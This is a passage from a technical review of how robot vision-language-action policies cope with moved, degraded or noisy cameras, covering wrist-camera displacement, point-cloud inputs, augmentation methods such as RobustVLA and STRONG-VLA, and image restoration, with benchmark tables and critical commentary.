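| Blur, fog or distortion | 76.7 | 51.4 | +25.3 |
| Light | 85.8 | 68.2 | +17.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | +8.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | +4.8 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | −0.1 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | −6.5 |

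The largest difference is partly due to the test design, because LIBERO-Plus moves only the third-person camera. The result shows that a second, undisturbed camera helps, but not that wrist cameras tolerate being moved.

The last row suggests a weakness of wrist cameras. When the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose, the wrist camera does too, so its first images differ from those in training, while the third-person camera still shows the table as usual. The 6.5-point gap is well outside sampling error for 2,000 attempts, although the two networks were trained separately.

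Fei and colleagues attribute the policies' tolerance of new lighting to the wrist camera, citing a test in which they blacked out camera images. With only the third-person image black, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts, compared with almost none when both images were black.

The test shows that a wrist view can be enough to complete many tasks. It does not measure how changes in light affect the wrist view, because it blacks out only the third-person image. The light perturbations in LIBERO-Plus change both images. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds more often under changed light (85.8%) than any of the three policies did with the wrist view alone, which suggests that the third-person image still contributes.

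Researchers could settle the question in a simulator by rendering one camera's image under new light and the other's under the original light, then swapping the lighting. Real wrist cameras may be more sensitive to lighting than simulated ones, because at close range the arm can cast a shadow over the object, and a white plate that fills the frame makes automatic exposure darken everything else.

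### When the wrist camera itself moves

In *WARP-VLA*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) reversed the LIBERO-Plus test by leaving the third-person camera in place and moving the wrist camera. They shifted it by 2, 4 or 6 centimetres in seven directions, with and without a tilt, and ran 560 trials on the LIBERO tasks at each distance.

They tested ordinary policies and two that learn about 3D geometry in training. Spatial Forcing trains the policy's features to match those of a geometric model, and GAM (Geometric Action Model) builds geometric knowledge into the network. They also adapted Jiang and colleagues' camera rays to the wrist camera and tested Heo and colleagues' redrawn images.

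| Policy | Original mount (%) | 2 cm, up to 3° (%) | 4 cm, up to 6° (%) | 6 cm, up to 9° (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 20.9 | 6.1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 86.1 | 26.1 | 11.8 |
| Spatial Forcing | 97.7 | 88.6 | 43.1 | 21.1 |
| GAM | 98.4 | 87.5 | 55.0 | 33.4 |
| π0.5 with camera rays | 92.3 | 86.8 | 60.0 | 40.2 |
| π0.5 with redrawn images | 97.1 | 93.6 | 73.8 | 49.5 |
| π0.5 with WARP-VLA | 98.2 | 95.5 | 80.5 | 58.8 |

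Displacing a wrist camera lowers success far more than displacing a third-person camera. In tests by Heo and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 45% of attempts after large shifts of the third-person camera, of up to 15 centimetres and 60°. In the wrist-camera test here, a shift of 6 centimetres and 9° left its success rate at 6.1%. Distance explains much of the difference. When a camera shifts by 6 centimetres, an object 20 centimetres away moves by 90 pixels in the image, but an object 1 metre away moves by only 18.

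The steep drop between 2 and 4 centimetres also has a plausible mechanical explanation. On a real arm, Lee and colleagues observed that π0.5 approached the target but failed to centre it between the fingers. They suggest that it kept using the visual alignment it had learned, which brought the object in front of the camera instead of the gripper. If so, the grasp misses by about as much as the camera has moved. A gripper that opens 8 centimetres has 2 centimetres to spare on each side of an object 4 centimetres wide, so the grasp could still succeed after the smallest shift but not after the larger ones.

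The policy failed even though the third-person camera worked normally throughout. A test with a black wrist image would show whether π0.5 needs the wrist view to work or fails because the displaced view gives it misleading information.

### Correcting the features of a moved wrist camera

WARP-VLA places an adapter between the frozen image encoder and the frozen policy. Lee and colleagues re-rendered 2,000 LIBERO demonstrations with the wrist camera in displaced positions. They then trained the adapter to turn the image tokens from each displaced view into the tokens of the original view at the same moment. Its error is

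d = ‖F(Xₚ, A) − X_c‖² / (S · D),

where Xₚ and X_c are the displaced and original tokens, S is the number of tokens and D the length of each. A is the average of the tokens over all the original training images, which serves as a reference for what the usual view looks like.

The adapter F mixes 15 variants of one correction, 13 for shifts and two for tilts. A small network sets the mix from the image tokens, so nobody has to measure where the camera is.

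The basic correction, a single adapter without the variants, provides most of the benefit. It averages 74.8% over the three distances, compared with 39.2% for plain π0.5 and 78.3% for the full system. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that correcting the features can be enough when the third-person camera moves.

The table's comparison with other methods favors WARP-VLA, whose training covered the whole range of tested shifts, while Spatial Forcing and GAM were trained mainly on images from the original camera mount. On LIBERO-Plus scenes not used to train the adapter, WARP-VLA's lead over redrawn images shrank to 1.8 points (56.5% against 54.7%).

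Much of the loss also remained in tests on a real robot. Lee and colleagues 3D-printed nine mounts that displaced the camera and ran ten tasks five times with each. π0.5's success rate fell from 78% to 36.7%. It reached 40.7% with redrawn images and 48.7% with WARP-VLA. An adapter cannot restore anything that is outside the camera's view. In one failure, the robot located the object correctly but opened the gripper too early, perhaps because the displaced camera showed too little of the gripper.

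### A head view beside wide-angle wrist cameras

A wider lens can also make up for a wrist camera's narrow view. Duan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views*, put a wide-angle camera on each wrist of a two-armed robot and tested whether a fixed head camera still helped. They trained π0.5 on 800 demonstrations per task and ran ten attempts for each combination of task and cameras. The "narrow" wrist views are crops that imitate an ordinary depth camera's field of view.

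| Wrist view | Head view | Put away four objects (%) | Nest baskets (%) | Put plates in a rack (%) | Total completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | None | 50 | 60 | 80 | 19 of 30 |
| Wide | Full image | 90 | 50 | 80 | 22 of 30 |
| Wide | Cropped to the task area | 80 | 80 | 100 | 26 of 30 |
| Narrow | None | 60 | 20 | 0 | 8 of 30 |
| Narrow | Full image | 70 | 30 | 0 | 10 of 30 |
| Narrow | Cropped to the task area | 30 | 50 | 90 | 17 of 30 |

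Duan and colleagues conclude that a head view does not consistently help when the wrist cameras already cover the objects, grippers and goal. Their main measure is a score out of 100, half for progress and half for a clean finish within a step limit. Adding the full head image to wide wrist views lowers the average score from 70.4 to 64.7.

The head view looks more helpful when judged by completion alone. In the task with four objects, the full head image raised completion from 50% to 90%, but none of those attempts counted as a clean finish. Over all three tasks, the cropped head view raised the number of completed attempts from 19 to 26 with wide wrist views and from 8 to 17 with narrow ones. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce gaps at least that large about 7% and 4% of the time. This is weak evidence that a cropped head view helps, especially when the wrist views are narrow.

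In the basket task, the cropped head image raised the share of attempts in which the robot located the baskets correctly from 40–60% to at least 90% at each of four wrist-view widths. At the two middle widths, the score still fell because the attempts took longer.

A wide view also uses more of a fixed number of pixels for background, and the policy may need more examples to learn what to ignore. With wide wrist views alone, the average score on the four-object task passed 60 with 800 demonstrations but not with 50 or 200, although the uncertainty was large in each case.

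A wider lens does not help when a solid object blocks the view. Duan and colleagues also placed a toy in one of two bins, with both wrist cameras facing the outer walls. Only the head camera could show which bin held the toy. They do not give a success rate for this case.

None of these tests degraded an image, so they show when a head view adds information but not whether it makes a policy more robust. Results from Hsu and colleagues suggest that a head view could make a policy less robust if the policy learns to rely on a fixed view that later changes.

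### From a depth image to points in space

A depth camera records the distance to the surface at each pixel. If a pixel is u to the right and v below the image centre, and the depth there is Z, the surface point in the camera's coordinates is

p = (u · Z/f, v · Z/f, Z).

The camera's extrinsics, a rotation R and a position t, then convert it to the robot's coordinates:

q = R · p + t.

Doing this for every pixel gives a point cloud. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 300 pixels looks straight down at a table from 1 metre. A point on the table that appears 60 pixels right of the image centre is 20 centimetres to the camera's right. If the camera slides 10 centimetres to the right, the point appears at 30 pixels, which puts it 10 centimetres to the camera's right. Adding the camera's 10-centimetre shift gives the original 20 centimetres. The policy therefore receives the same position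 as before and needs no training on moved cameras to locate the point.

A point cloud still depends on the viewpoint in that it contains only surfaces that face the camera. If the camera moves to the other side of a mug, the handle may disappear from the cloud, even though every remaining point is in the correct place.

For a wrist camera, t and R change with every movement, so the system has to calculate them from the gripper's position and the fixed offset between gripper and camera. If the mount slips by 4 centimetres and nobody updates the offset, every point is wrong by 4 centimetres.

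### Small policies that act on points

Ze, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *3D Diffusion Policy*, built a policy on this idea, called DP3. It takes no written instruction, so it is not a VLA policy. It works in four steps:

1. One camera takes a depth image of 84 by 84 pixels, and the system converts it to points in space.
2. The system discards points outside a box around the workspace, which removes the table and floor.
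3. It keeps 512 or 1,024 points, chosen to be as far apart as possible.
4. A small network turns them into a list of 64 numbers, and a diffusion model uses this list and the robot's pose to produce the motion.

DP3 does not use colour, so a red lamp or a repainted wall changes its input only if it disturbs the depth sensor. On 72 simulated tasks it averaged 74.4% success, compared with 59.8% for the image-based Diffusion Policy. On a real robot, trained with 40 demonstrations of each of four tasks, it succeeded in 85% of attempts. Ze and colleagues also report that it generalised excellently to new viewpoints and appearances on the real robot.

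Using 3D points as input is not enough to make a good policy. When Ze and colleagues gave the same point encoder to two older imitation-learning methods, average success on ten tasks rose only from 9.8% to 14.5% for one and from 5.0% to 10.4% for the other. Diffusion Policy reached 44.0% on those tasks with ordinary images.

*Point Cloud Matters* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of input on 19 simulated tasks, training ACT and Diffusion Policy from scratch with each kind. The ACT column below shows the paper's averages, and the Diffusion Policy column is calculated from its results for each task.

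| Input | Encoder | ACT (%) | Diffusion Policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | ResNet | 32 | 13 |
| Colour image | ViT | 23 | 8 |
| Colour with depth as a fourth channel | ResNet | 34 | 23 |
| Colour with depth as a fourth channel | ViT | 15 | 13 |
| Colour and depth, processed separately | MultiViT | 18 | 6 |
| Point cloud | SpUNet | 37 | 20 |
| Point cloud | PointNet | 39 | 23 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that point clouds work best and that adding a raw depth image generally harms performance. They suggest depth values are hard to learn from because they differ so much between nearby objects and the distant background.

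Their results only partly support this. With Diffusion Policy and a ResNet encoder, adding depth to the colour image as a fourth channel raises the average from 13% to 23%, which equals the result for the better point-cloud encoder. They state that the two point-cloud encoders beat the best other input by 54% and 77% with Diffusion Policy, but those figures match the margins over the colour image alone. The evidence for ACT is more consistent, although PointNet leads colour with depth by only five points.

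Zhu and colleagues also tested changed camera views, lighting and appearance without further training, and report that point clouds were significantly more robust to these changes. They recommend keeping the colour of each point, whereas Ze and colleagues remove it to make the policy less dependent on appearance. The better choice depends on the task, because a policy without colour input cannot tell a red button from a green one. Zhu and colleagues could not run their depth-only test on one simulator's tasks because the colours in those tasks vary.

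### Point clouds in VLA policies

A VLA policy needs colour images to connect a phrase such as "the red mug" to the scene, so developers usually add point clouds as an extra input instead of replacing the images. This is difficult because the vision-language model was trained on ordinary pictures, not point clouds.

*PointACT* (2026) distinguishes designs by where the point cloud enters the policy. Some feed the points straight into the vision-language model, which takes much more computation and may disturb what the model learned in pretraining. Others send a coarse summary of the cloud to a separate action network, and this summary can lose fine geometry. PointACT lets the action tokens use point features at several levels of detail and preserves the pretrained model. It does not require the points to line up with the image pixels, which would take calibrated cameras or a reconstruction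 from several views.

*CoRe-VLA* (2026) points out that world-action models tolerate changes in lighting and noise but remain sensitive to moved cameras. This sensitivity is an argument for giving a policy explicit geometry.

Spatial Forcing and GAM encode some scene geometry, but this is a weaker approach than using a true point cloud, and both lose most of their successes when the wrist camera moves by 6 centimetres. The shape of a scene is not enough for a policy to determine where its camera is. A policy with a true point cloud gets that information from the extrinsics, as long as they are correct. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* instead uses CamVLA, which needs neither extrinsics nor a depth sensor.

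### Calibration errors and missing depth

An error in the extrinsics moves the whole point cloud, just as it shifts objects in a re-rendered image. The gripper's points move too, but the joint readings still give its true position, so the two inputs no longer match. A policy that compares the gripper's points with the mug's points could still succeed, while one that takes the gripper's position from the joint readings would miss.

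The sensor adds errors of its own. A stereo depth camera finds the same spot in two images and measures how far it shifts between them. If the lenses are a distance b apart and the measured shift is off by e pixels, the error in depth is about

e · Z² / (f · b).

A stereo depth camera with lenses 5 centimetres apart, a focal length of 600 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel has a depth error of 2 millimetres at half a metre, 8 millimetres at 1 metre and 33 millimetres at 2 metres. A depth camera should therefore be as close to the work as its minimum range allows. Below that range it returns no usable depth, which is a problem for a wrist camera because it gets very close to objects during a grasp.

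Many depth cameras project infrared light onto the scene, and they fail on some surfaces. Polished metal either reflects the light away from the sensor, leaving a hole in the point cloud, or produces points at the distance of whatever it mirrors. Light passes through a drinking glass, so the camera may record the table behind it. Direct sunlight contains enough infrared to overwhelm the projected pattern, so a sunlit window can cause glare in the colour image and missing points in the depth image at the same time.

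How much this matters depends on how the policy processes the points. DP3's encoder calculates features for each point and keeps only the largest value of each feature across the cloud. Removing a point changes the result only if that point supplied a maximum, so the encoder can tolerate scattered gaps. But a single stray point can set a maximum. Choosing points that are far apart also makes stray points more likely to be kept, unless they fall outside the box around the workspace.

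Simulators render exact depth unless the designers add errors, so simulated scores tend to overstate the performance of policies that use depth. *CoRe-VLA* warns that reconstruction from depth images depends strongly on accurate depth and on how much of the scene the cameras cover. *Any3D-VLA* (2026) uses diverse point clouds to make a VLA policy more robust to noisy depth and changed viewpoints.

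A useful hardware test would run the same policy with colour images alone and with added depth, on matt, shiny and transparent objects, in sunlight and with the blinds closed. If adding depth lowered success on transparent objects in sunlight, the extra sensor would have made the policy less robust in that condition.

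## Training on degraded images

If engineers can predict which faults the cameras will have, they can train the policy on images that contain those faults, usually through augmentation. During training, software adds noise to a recorded image, changes its colours or covers part of it, then pairs the result with the command the operator gave when the image was recorded. One recording can supply thousands of degraded versions without anyone operating the robot again.

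### When the recorded command still fits

Augmenting training images only works if the recorded robot command is still correct for the altered image. Noise, mild blur and lighting changes meet this condition because they don't change the positions of objects in the scene.

Masking the mug is a harder case because the correct command stays the same, but the image no longer shows where the mug is. If another camera still shows it, the policy can learn to use that view. Otherwise, it can reduce its training error only by guessing that the mug is in its usual place, which could strengthen the memorised positions that Fei and colleagues found. Strong colour changes carry a similar risk, since a red mug may look brown in the image while the instruction still contains the word "red".

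Shifting a training image can make its recorded command wrong. In a third-person image, a shift looks much like a small turn of the camera, so a command relative to the robot's base is still correct. In the image from a wrist camera with a focal length of 300 pixels, a shift of 30 pixels makes an object 20 centimetres away appear 2 centimetres to one side. The image then resembles the view from a gripper 2 centimetres to one side, where the operator would have given a different command. The gripper's fingers shift in the image too, so the policy could recognise the edit, but it may instead learn to ignore offsets that it needs to correct. Pix2Act avoids this by shifting the action along with the image.

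### Selecting the most harmful perturbation

Guo and colleagues compared random augmentation with a more selective method, RobustVLA, under 17 perturbations. Six alter the image (noise, dead pixels, blur, colour, rotation and shift), three alter the instruction, and five disturb the motor commands. The other three are changing light, irrelevant objects and a push on the arm.

RobustVLA adds two terms to π0's normal training loss. As before, A is the recorded action chunk, z is random noise, A_τ is their mixture, o is the observation, and the network v should output the direction A − z. The term for degraded input is

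L_in = ‖v(A_τ, ω(o)) − (A − z)‖²,

where ω is the perturbation. Guo and colleagues describe this as enforcing consistent actions, but it never compares the clean and perturbed predictions directly. Both have to match the same recorded command, so the term is a form of augmentation. They also adjust each pixel by up to 8 grey levels in whichever direction increases the error.

The term for disturbed actions is

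L_out = max ‖v(A_τ + τδ, o) − (A + δ − z)‖²,

where the maximum is over small changes δ to the recorded commands, of at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. The software finds a harmful δ in three small steps, each in the direction that raises the error. Ignoring δ's effect on the network's input, the worst case turns an error of size e into e + 0.03. The square of a 0.02 error then grows about sixfold, while that of a 0.2 error grows by only a third. Guo and colleagues interpret the term as a penalty on outliers, but by this calculation it mainly gives small errors more weight.

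At each training step, a rule called the upper confidence bound (UCB) selects ω. It comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while still trying the others. Each perturbation i gets the score

r_i + α · √(ln n / N_i),

where r_i is how much the perturbation has recently raised the loss, n is the number of steps so far, N_i is how often the rule has selected that perturbation, and α is 1. Suppose that after 100 steps, dead pixels have r = 0.8 and 40 uses, and blur has r = 0.3 and 5 uses. The scores are 1.14 and 1.26, so the rule selects blur, which has had too few trials to rule it out. As the trials add up, the second part of the score shrinks and the most harmful perturbations come up most often.

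The table gives success rates on LIBERO for the visual tests, with the average over all 17 perturbations in the last row.

| Test | π0 (%) | Random augmentation (%) | RobustVLA without UCB (%) | RobustVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 96.0 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Strong noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 84.3 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Slight blur | 93.7 | 88.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
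| Colour changes | 61.7 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Image rotation | 73.3 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 94.4 |
| Image shift | 74.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 92.7 |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1 | 80.8 | 91.2 | 94.2 |
| Changing light | 94.3 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 95.6 |
| All 17 perturbations | 62.6 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 76.6 |

Random augmentation helps with noise, dead pixels and rotation but lowers success in the other five visual tests. Guo and colleagues suspect the policy overfits to a few easy perturbations. Another baseline, BYOVLA, edits distracting regions out of the images during use and averages 64.0% success.

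The UCB rule appears to matter a great deal, since removing it lowers the average over the six image perturbations from 90.0% to 75.6%. But Guo and colleagues do not report how often each perturbation came up without the rule, and oddly, the version without it handles shifted images worse than plain π0. With the action term alone, the image average is 62.0%, about the same as π0's 62.6%.

RobustVLA trains on the same kinds of image perturbation that the tests use, so these scores are little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar faults. Guo and colleagues name only one perturbation as absent from training, the push on the arm, and success there rises only from 37.1% to 40.8%. Stronger noise is less of a problem, as RobustVLA's lead over π0 grows from 1.9 points at a noise level of about 10 grey levels to 74.7 points at about 89, above the 70 used in the main test.

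The method's results also depend on the policy it starts from. Applied to OpenVLA, it raises success under strong noise from 0.8% to 60.9%, but under rotation only from 22.3% to 26.6%, and under changing light it makes almost no difference (64.4% before and 64.9% after). The method adds computation only during training, and the finished policy has the same size and speed as before.

### Degraded images first, clean images last

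Xie and colleagues argue that mixing clean and degraded images in training creates a conflict, because the policy learns to attend to fine detail from clean images and to ignore it from degraded ones. Their method, STRONG-VLA, therefore separates training on the two kinds of images.

1. In Stage I, the policy trains for 50,000 steps with perturbed input, first with altered instructions and then with altered images. Perturbations become more frequent and more severe over time.
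2. In Stage II, it trains for 8,000 steps on clean recordings only, at a tenth of the learning rate.

Xie and colleagues score the severity of each perturbation from 0 to 1. For noise and colour, the score is the relative change in pixel values, ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖. For masks, it is the fraction of the image covered, and for shifts and rotations, the fraction of the maximum allowed. Perturbations with the same score may therefore not be equally hard for the policy.

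The evaluation covered 28 perturbations, 16 of them visual. The table shows the average change in LIBERO success rate, in percentage points, compared with the original policy.

| Test | In Stage I? | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | Yes | −1.00 | −0.75 | +2.75 |
| Noise and colour changes | Yes | +1.90 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| Blocked areas | Yes | +5.25 | +2.00 | +3.63 |
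| Shift, rotation and cropping | Yes | +6.67 | +5.25 | +18.83 |
| Noise that varies between frames | No | +0.06 | −0.63 | +1.44 |

Among the visual perturbations, the largest gain is on shifted images, where π0 rises by 36 points to 88.75%. Gains under noise are small, partly because the noise is mild and leaves OpenVLA-OFT and π0 little lost performance to recover.

The "unseen" visual tests are also similar to the training conditions. They use the same four noise formulas as Stage I but vary the noise from frame to frame. OpenVLA processes one frame at a time, so it can't detect that variation, and each image looks like one from its training. These results therefore can't show whether the training would help with a different kind of fault, such as compression or glare.

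Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using OpenVLA:

| Training | Visual perturbations in Stage I (%) | Held-out visual perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.04 | 68.56 |
| Clean and perturbed input mixed | 51.13 | 67.44 |
| Stage I only | 45.00 | 64.81 |
| Both stages, severity not increasing | 46.10 | 64.44 |
| Full STRONG-VLA | 51.25 | 68.63 |

For altered images, training in separate stages is barely better than mixing everything together (51.25% against 51.13%). The advantage is clearer for altered instructions (68.14% against 65.57%). Measurements from the same study suggest why. They compare the directions in which clean and perturbed examples push the network's parameters, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. The original OpenVLA scores 0.51 for altered images and 0.09 for altered instructions, so degraded images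 already push its parameters in partly the same direction as clean ones.

Stage I alone makes the policy worse on the images it trained on, and the improvement comes from the clean training in Stage II. Xie and colleagues did not train the original OpenVLA for the same 8,000 extra steps of clean training, so part of the gain may come from further training of any kind.

With π0, STRONG-VLA and RobustVLA perform almost equally well under rotation and shift. STRONG-VLA does better under colour changes (93.3% against 69.5%) and worse under strong noise (81.3% against 93.8%). The baseline scores in the STRONG-VLA paper match those from Guo and colleagues to the decimal, so they were probably taken from that earlier work rather than from new runs, and small differences mean little.

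Training a policy on an image fault at one strength does not guarantee that it will tolerate the same fault at another. After STRONG-VLA training, OpenVLA succeeds in 65.0% of attempts under mild noise but in 1.0% under noise of 70 grey levels.

### Replayed recordings in altered scenes

Fei and colleagues created training data for LIBERO-Plus by changing the simulated scene instead of filtering finished images. They replayed the original LIBERO commands with new lighting, textures, camera positions, image noise, instructions or irrelevant objects, and kept only the successful runs, which gave them more than 20,000 recordings. They left out scenes with a moved target because replaying the original commands there was unreliable.

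Fei and colleagues then retrained OpenVLA-OFT_m and measured these success rates on the filtered benchmark:

| What changed | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Blur, fog or distortion | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Light | 92.7 | 94.9 |

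About half of the gain in the total score comes from the camera tests. The training cameras differ from the test cameras by only 5°, so the policy had learned from nearly every test viewpoint. The noise tests also use the same kinds of filter as training, with different settings. The background result is better evidence of generalisation because the training set excludes the test textures. However, the policy could gain at most nine points on that test.

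Success from new starting poses rose by almost nine points even though the training set did not vary the pose. The gain may come from the greater variety of scenes or from the 100,000 additional training steps. Training a policy for equally long on the original recordings would help separate the two. The results table also omits a clean score for the retrained policy, so the effect of retraining on clean success is unknown.

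### Tests with real cameras

On a real robot, Guo and colleagues trained π0 and RobustVLA with 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Both succeeded every time without perturbations. Under image filters, a neon light, irrelevant objects, motor noise and garbled speech, RobustVLA's average success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's.

More demonstrations closed only part of the gap between π0 and RobustVLA. On the first task, π0's success rate under these disturbances rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 60% with 50 and 65% with 100, while RobustVLA reached 92.5% with 25. Each figure comes from about 40 attempts, so the difference between the models is too large to be chance. However, the figures combine visual and other disturbances.

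Xie and colleagues also used software filters on their real arm. Across two tasks with altered colours, rotated images and changing noise, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 29 of 60 attempts before STRONG-VLA training and 42 of 60 afterwards. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). With clean images, success on one task fell from eight of ten attempts to six, which could easily be chance.

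In the two experiments, only the neon light changed the illumination that the real cameras recorded. Neither team tested image noise in a dark room, motion blur from a moving wrist camera, or dirt on a lens. Augmentation also usually adds one fault at a time, although real faults often occur together.

An alternative is to vary the real scene while recording demonstrations, but there can be too many combinations to record. Five factors with four values each, such as four table textures and four table heights, give 4⁵ = 1,024 scenes. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie et al., 2024) tested whether a policy can learn the values separately and combine them itself. In one strategy, "L", the operator changes one factor at a time from a base scene, which takes only 16 scenes in this example. In another, "Stair", the operator also changes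 one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes, so the recordings contain more varied combinations.

On a real robot, a policy trained on scenes varied this way succeeded in 59 of 90 unfamiliar combinations, compared with 22 of 90 for a policy trained on data in which the operator varied nothing. In entirely new environments, the first policy succeeded 77.5% of the time and the second 2.5%. The first policy's results depended heavily on BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations. Without it, the policy's success fell to 28 of 90 combinations and 27.5% in new environments.

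The policies that Gao and colleagues trained receive a goal state instead of a written instruction, so they are not VLA policies. The study varied textures, objects and camera position but not lighting or image noise. Its results still qualify the finding by Fei and colleagues that pairs of perturbations do more damage than expected, because OpenVLA-OFT had not been trained on either change in each pair, whereas Gao and colleagues had trained their policies on each value separately.

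### Pretraining instead of augmentation

The benefit of BridgeData V2 suggests that broad pretraining might provide robustness without training on artificially degraded images. On LIBERO-Plus, *TBD-VLA* (2026) compares one policy with and without large-scale pretraining. Averaged over the four suites, pretraining raises the success rate from 29% to 88% with a moved camera, and from 62% to 90% under blur, fog or distortion. Under new lighting, the policy succeeds in 89% of attempts even without pretraining.

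These results are close to those of OpenVLA-OFT_m after retraining on perturbed scenes. Pretraining may also explain why TBD-VLA tolerates blur so well in LIBERO-MOR.

World-action models are pretrained on video, and their results vary much more. The table gives total LIBERO-Plus scores from *Faster-WAM* (2026) and *Robust-WAM* (2026), which train these models on ordinary LIBERO recordings.

| Policy | Pretrained to generate video? | LIBERO-Plus total (%) |
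|---|---|---|
| LDA-1B | No | 45.5 |
| Fast-WAM | Yes | 51.5 |
| Faster-WAM | Yes, same video model as Fast-WAM | 78.3 |
| GE-Act with Robust-WAM | Yes | 80.9 |

Fast-WAM and Faster-WAM perform about equally on clean LIBERO but differ by 26.8 points under perturbation, so video pretraining alone does not guarantee robustness. *Faster-WAM* attributes the gap to its design, which puts more of the network's capacity in the video model and less in the part that produces actions. Robust-WAM, which trains a policy to predict the meaning of future scenes as well as their appearance, raises Fast-WAM's score by 18.9 points under blur and fog and by 11.3 points under new lighting.

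Learning to predict the future can also help policies that don't start from a video model. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compares four ways of adding such predictions to a VLA policy, and all four improve success on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports the best results among the policies it compares on five of the seven LIBERO-Plus factors, with clear advantages when lighting or backgrounds change.

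Moved cameras remain difficult for some of these systems. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, but acknowledges that its method does not solve viewpoint shifts.

The final training stage can also undo some of the benefit of pretraining. *iWAM* (2026) found that continuing to train Fast-WAM's video model on LIBERO's narrow set of actions makes it generalise substantially worse. Adapting the video model first and then freezing it while the action part trains avoids much of this loss. Retraining a whole policy on clean recordings from a single workplace may therefore make it less tolerant of unfamiliar images.

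## Correcting the input or the policy during operation

Training on degraded images prepares a policy for faults engineers can foresee. If an unforeseen fault appears while the robot is working, software can repair each image before the policy receives it, choose among several action chunks the policy predicts, or adjust the policy's parameters. Adjusting the parameters during use, without labelled data, is called test-time adaptation.

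### Restoring a corrupted image

AnyCamVLA already repairs images in one sense, since it redraws them from the camera's old position. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, address damage to the image itself. Their Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT) is a network that sits between the camera and the policy. It learns from pairs of damaged and clean images, which they made in three steps:

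1. A pretrained policy performs each task in a simulator with clean images, and they keep one successful run per task.
2. Software splits the runs into frames and damages copies of them with a black square in the centre, random noise, water drops, or black horizontal lines over 20% or 50% of the image.
3. CRT receives a damaged copy and learns to output the original.

This produced 27,310 pairs from the ten LIBERO-Long tasks and 21,350 from the 50 tasks of Meta-World, another simulated benchmark. Each benchmark has its own CRT network. The training loss has three parts:

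L = 10 · L_pixel + L_structure + 0.05 · L_adv.

L_pixel is the average absolute difference between restored and original pixels, and using it alone tends to produce blurry edges. L_structure is 1 minus a standard similarity score that compares brightness, contrast and structure. For L_adv, a second network learns to distinguish restored images from originals, and CRT's loss falls when that network classifies a restored image as an original. This favours sharp, realistic images, but a realistic image can still misrepresent the scene, so the term has a small weight.

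None of the three parts measures the effect on the robot's motion. Suppose a mug covers 2% of the image and differs from the table by 100 grey levels. If CRT leaves it out, the average pixel error rises by only 2 grey levels, as much as a barely visible haze over the whole image would add. SPARC's decoder, by contrast, learned from the error in π0.5's actions.

The table gives success rates without and with CRT.

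| Fault | π0.5, LIBERO-Long (%) | SmolVLA, LIBERO-Long (%) | SmolVLA, Meta-World (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 | 58 → 47 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 | 33 → 40.6 |
| Random noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 | 27.6 → 34.6 |
| Black lines, 50% of the image | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 | 20.6 → 32.2 |
| Black lines, 20% of the image | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 | 20 → 41.4 |
| Water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 | 40 → 43.3 |

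π0.5 almost always fails when black lines cover half the image, and CRT restores its success rate to nearly the original level. Lines are relatively easy to repair because a missing row usually has a visible row nearby. The recovery also shows that the visible half of the image contains enough information for these tasks, so π0.5 fails mainly because the striped images are unfamiliar.

Under random noise, π0.5 succeeds in 87% of attempts without CRT and 79% with it. CRT has little to recover there, and its own errors apparently reduce success more than the noise does. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list this drop among their examples of recovery. The drop may also be due to chance. The LIBERO scores are all whole percentages, which would fit 100 attempts per condition. With that many attempts, a gap as large as this one, or the one between 43% and 33%, would arise by chance nearly one time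 in five.

The harm to clean images is better established on Meta-World, where most of the scores are consistent with 500 attempts. With that many attempts, a drop from 58% to 47% is far too large to be chance. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest that smaller policies cope less well with the slight changes that restoration introduces, but comparing two policies can't separate the effect of size from that of their other differences. They also propose switching CRT on only when the system detects corruption. That would protect clean images, but not images with mild noise that the policy already tolerates.

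### Plausible but false repairs

The most surprising result in the table is that π0.5 does as well with the black square as with clean images, even though the square hides the centre of the workspace and CRT has to fill it in from the surroundings. This may be because CRT learned from these same ten tasks what usually stands in the centre.

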